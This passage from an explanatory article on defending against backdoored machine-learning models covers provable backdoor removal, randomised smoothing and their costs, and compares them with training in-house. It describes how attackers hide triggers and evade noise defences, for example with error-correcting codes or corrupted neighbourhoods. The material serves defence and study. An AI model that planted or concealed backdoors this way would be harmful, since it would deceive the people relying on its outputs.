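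Snoogle can also choose where the corrected score falls within the margin of error. An improved version estimates this bias from some correctly labelled examples and subtracts it, so Snoogle cannot push the average score up or down. This version assumes that the noise in the true labels is harmless, and it reduces the magnification only slightly.

### Which models the theorems cover

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove results for three kinds of relationship between the inputs and the true answer.

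| True relationship | What the client gets | Labelled examples needed | Learning the same thing from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to linear, with *n* inputs | One corrected answer at a time | None in the basic version | At least about *n* examples |
| Close to a polynomial, such as one with squares and products of the inputs | One corrected answer at a time | None | Far more examples, growing as a power of *n* |
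| Yes-or-no inputs, with every relevant pattern having a strong effect | A whole new model | Some | For some of these functions, no efficient method is known |

For linear functions, the client must ask the model the same number of questions however many inputs there are. For polynomials, that number grows only with the degree (the highest power involved), but the magnification of errors grows very quickly.

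The third result covers functions that depend on only a few inputs, and decision trees that use only a few questions. A pattern here is whether the number of "yes" values among certain inputs is odd or even. The client queries the suspect model to find out which patterns matter, then discards it and builds a new model from those patterns, measuring the strength of each from its own labelled examples. If the suspect model is accurate enough, the list of patterns will almost certainly be the same whether or not that model has a backdoor, so the new model contains nothing that the attacker chose.

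These methods need fewer resources than training because the client can test the suspect model on any input it chooses. Someone learning from ordinary records is limited to the cases that happen to occur, which makes some functions far harder to learn. For example, cryptographers believe that no efficient method can learn an odd-or-even pattern from noisy random examples, although the pattern is easy to learn with chosen inputs. If the true answers have no structure, choosing inputs gives no such advantage, and cleaning a model takes about as many examples as learning from scratch.

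The guarantee requires only that the model be accurate on average, which the client can test. It makes no assumption about how the backdoor got in, so it would cover one from a corrupt library or chip as well as one from Snoogle. But the client should keep its own copy of the model, because the theorems assume that the model's answers are fixed. A provider running the model on its own server could notice a series of questions along one line and change the model's answers.

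The third theorem can require very high accuracy. For a decision tree that uses up to three questions, the suspect model can be wrong on at most one input in about 2,300. For ten questions, the limit is one in 38 million. Confirming that with 95% confidence would take more than 100 million labelled examples, even if the model got every one right. The theorem also assumes that every combination of inputs is equally common, which is not true of loan applications.

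The linear method is also of little use to the bank, because the bank could train its own model. A laptop can fit a linear score with five inputs in less than a second. The method reduces the number of labelled examples needed rather than the computing time, so it would be most useful where each label requires an expensive experiment or an expert's judgement.

Correcting answers in this way is much further from working for language models. A user would need to turn a prompt into several random prompts whose answers together determine the answer to the original. Nobody knows how to do that for a request to summarise a letter or write a program. Vafa lists as an open question whether natural language has any useful property of this kind.

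### Averaging over noisy copies

A simpler defence is randomised smoothing, described earlier as a measure of robustness. The client runs the model on noisy copies of the input and accepts the most common answer. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a similar procedure makes a model give nearly the same answer to inputs that are close together, however the model was made. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change to the input, the change has almost no effect.

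This would stop the fraud ring whose loans all end in the same two digits. If the bank adds a random whole number between −50 and 50 to the requested amount in each copy, only one copy in 101 keeps the ending, and the others outvote it. A change of at most $50 hardly affects the risk of a large loan.

An attacker who hides a 512-bit signature in the lowest-order bits of a picture changes at most 512 values by one step each. The total change, measured as a straight-line distance, is at most √512, or about 23. If 99% of the noisy copies of the original picture get the same answer, the guarantee covers changes of up to 2.3 times the noise level. Noise of about 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 would therefore be enough to cover the attacker's change, and the picture would still be easy to recognise.

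Sparse Backdoor, the attack on image classifiers described earlier, can change every value by up to 24. A small CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so the distance could reach about 1,330. The guarantee would then require noise of about 570, more than twice the scale, which would leave nothing of the picture. Weaker noise might still disrupt the trigger, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

An attacker who knows that the client will add noise to inputs can prepare for it. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the signature backdoor can use an error-correcting code, which lets the verifier recover the signature from a noisy input as long as the noise is much smaller than the attacker's change to the input. The client can add more noise, but that also makes the model's ordinary answers worse.

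Noise also fails when the attacker corrupts all the inputs near a given one. If Snoogle's classifier approves everyone who works for a certain employer, slightly changing the amount or the applicant's age makes no difference, because every noisy copy still names the employer. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that an attacker can do this around any chosen input without noticeably lowering the model's overall accuracy. Their method avoids the problem by querying the model at random points, most of them far from that input.

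This defence adds computation every time the client uses the model. A few noisy copies of the input may be enough for a vote, but showing with 95% confidence that at least 99% of such copies get the same answer takes about 300 copies, all of which must agree. That is practical for a loan classifier, but it would make a language model 300 times as expensive to run. It is also unclear how to add slight noise to a prompt, because replacing words at random might remove a trigger but could also change the request.

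### Compared with training in-house

The table sets these methods beside training from scratch on owned machines.

| Method | Main requirement | Extra cost | Backdoors it can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of training | The client specifies the program, data and seed | Considerably more than the training itself | Those in the data, the program or the base model |
| Repeating 20% of the steps | As above, and several providers that don't collude | 40% of the computing with two extra providers, 140% with seven | As above, and some planted in unchecked steps |
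| Removal without detection | A simple true relationship and a very accurate model | Extra questions to the model and sometimes labelled examples | None beyond the margin of error, if the assumptions hold |
| Averaging over noisy copies | Noise much larger than the attacker's change | Up to hundreds of runs for each answer | Those with large changes or whole corrupted neighbourhoods |
| Training in-house | Expertise, staff and machines | Salaries and the cost of owning the machines | Those from data, software, chips or staff |

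A client that can use the first two methods has already done much of the work of training in-house, because it has chosen the data, written or reviewed the program and fixed the seed. If it rents machines and starts the program itself, it pays about the same for computing as it would pay an honest contractor, and needs some staff to keep the run going. Paying Snoogle to train the model and others to check it makes sense mainly when Snoogle has machines that the client can't rent.

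The bank can train its classifier on a laptop, so it needs only Snoogle's expertise. Hiring someone who can write the training program, or judge whether Snoogle's program does what Snoogle claims, would protect the bank better than a proof would.

Checking is more useful to organisations that already train in-house but rent the machines, because they know exactly what the cloud operator should have computed. If they fix the seed for every server, results from honest operators should differ only by rounding, so a short repeat on a second cloud can be a stricter check than in the tests above. They can also compare the weights directly, so the lack of a measure for models that write text doesn't matter. Repeating a fifth of the run would add 20% to the computing bill. If the two clouds' results differed by more than rounding, they would need a third cloud to find out which was wrong.
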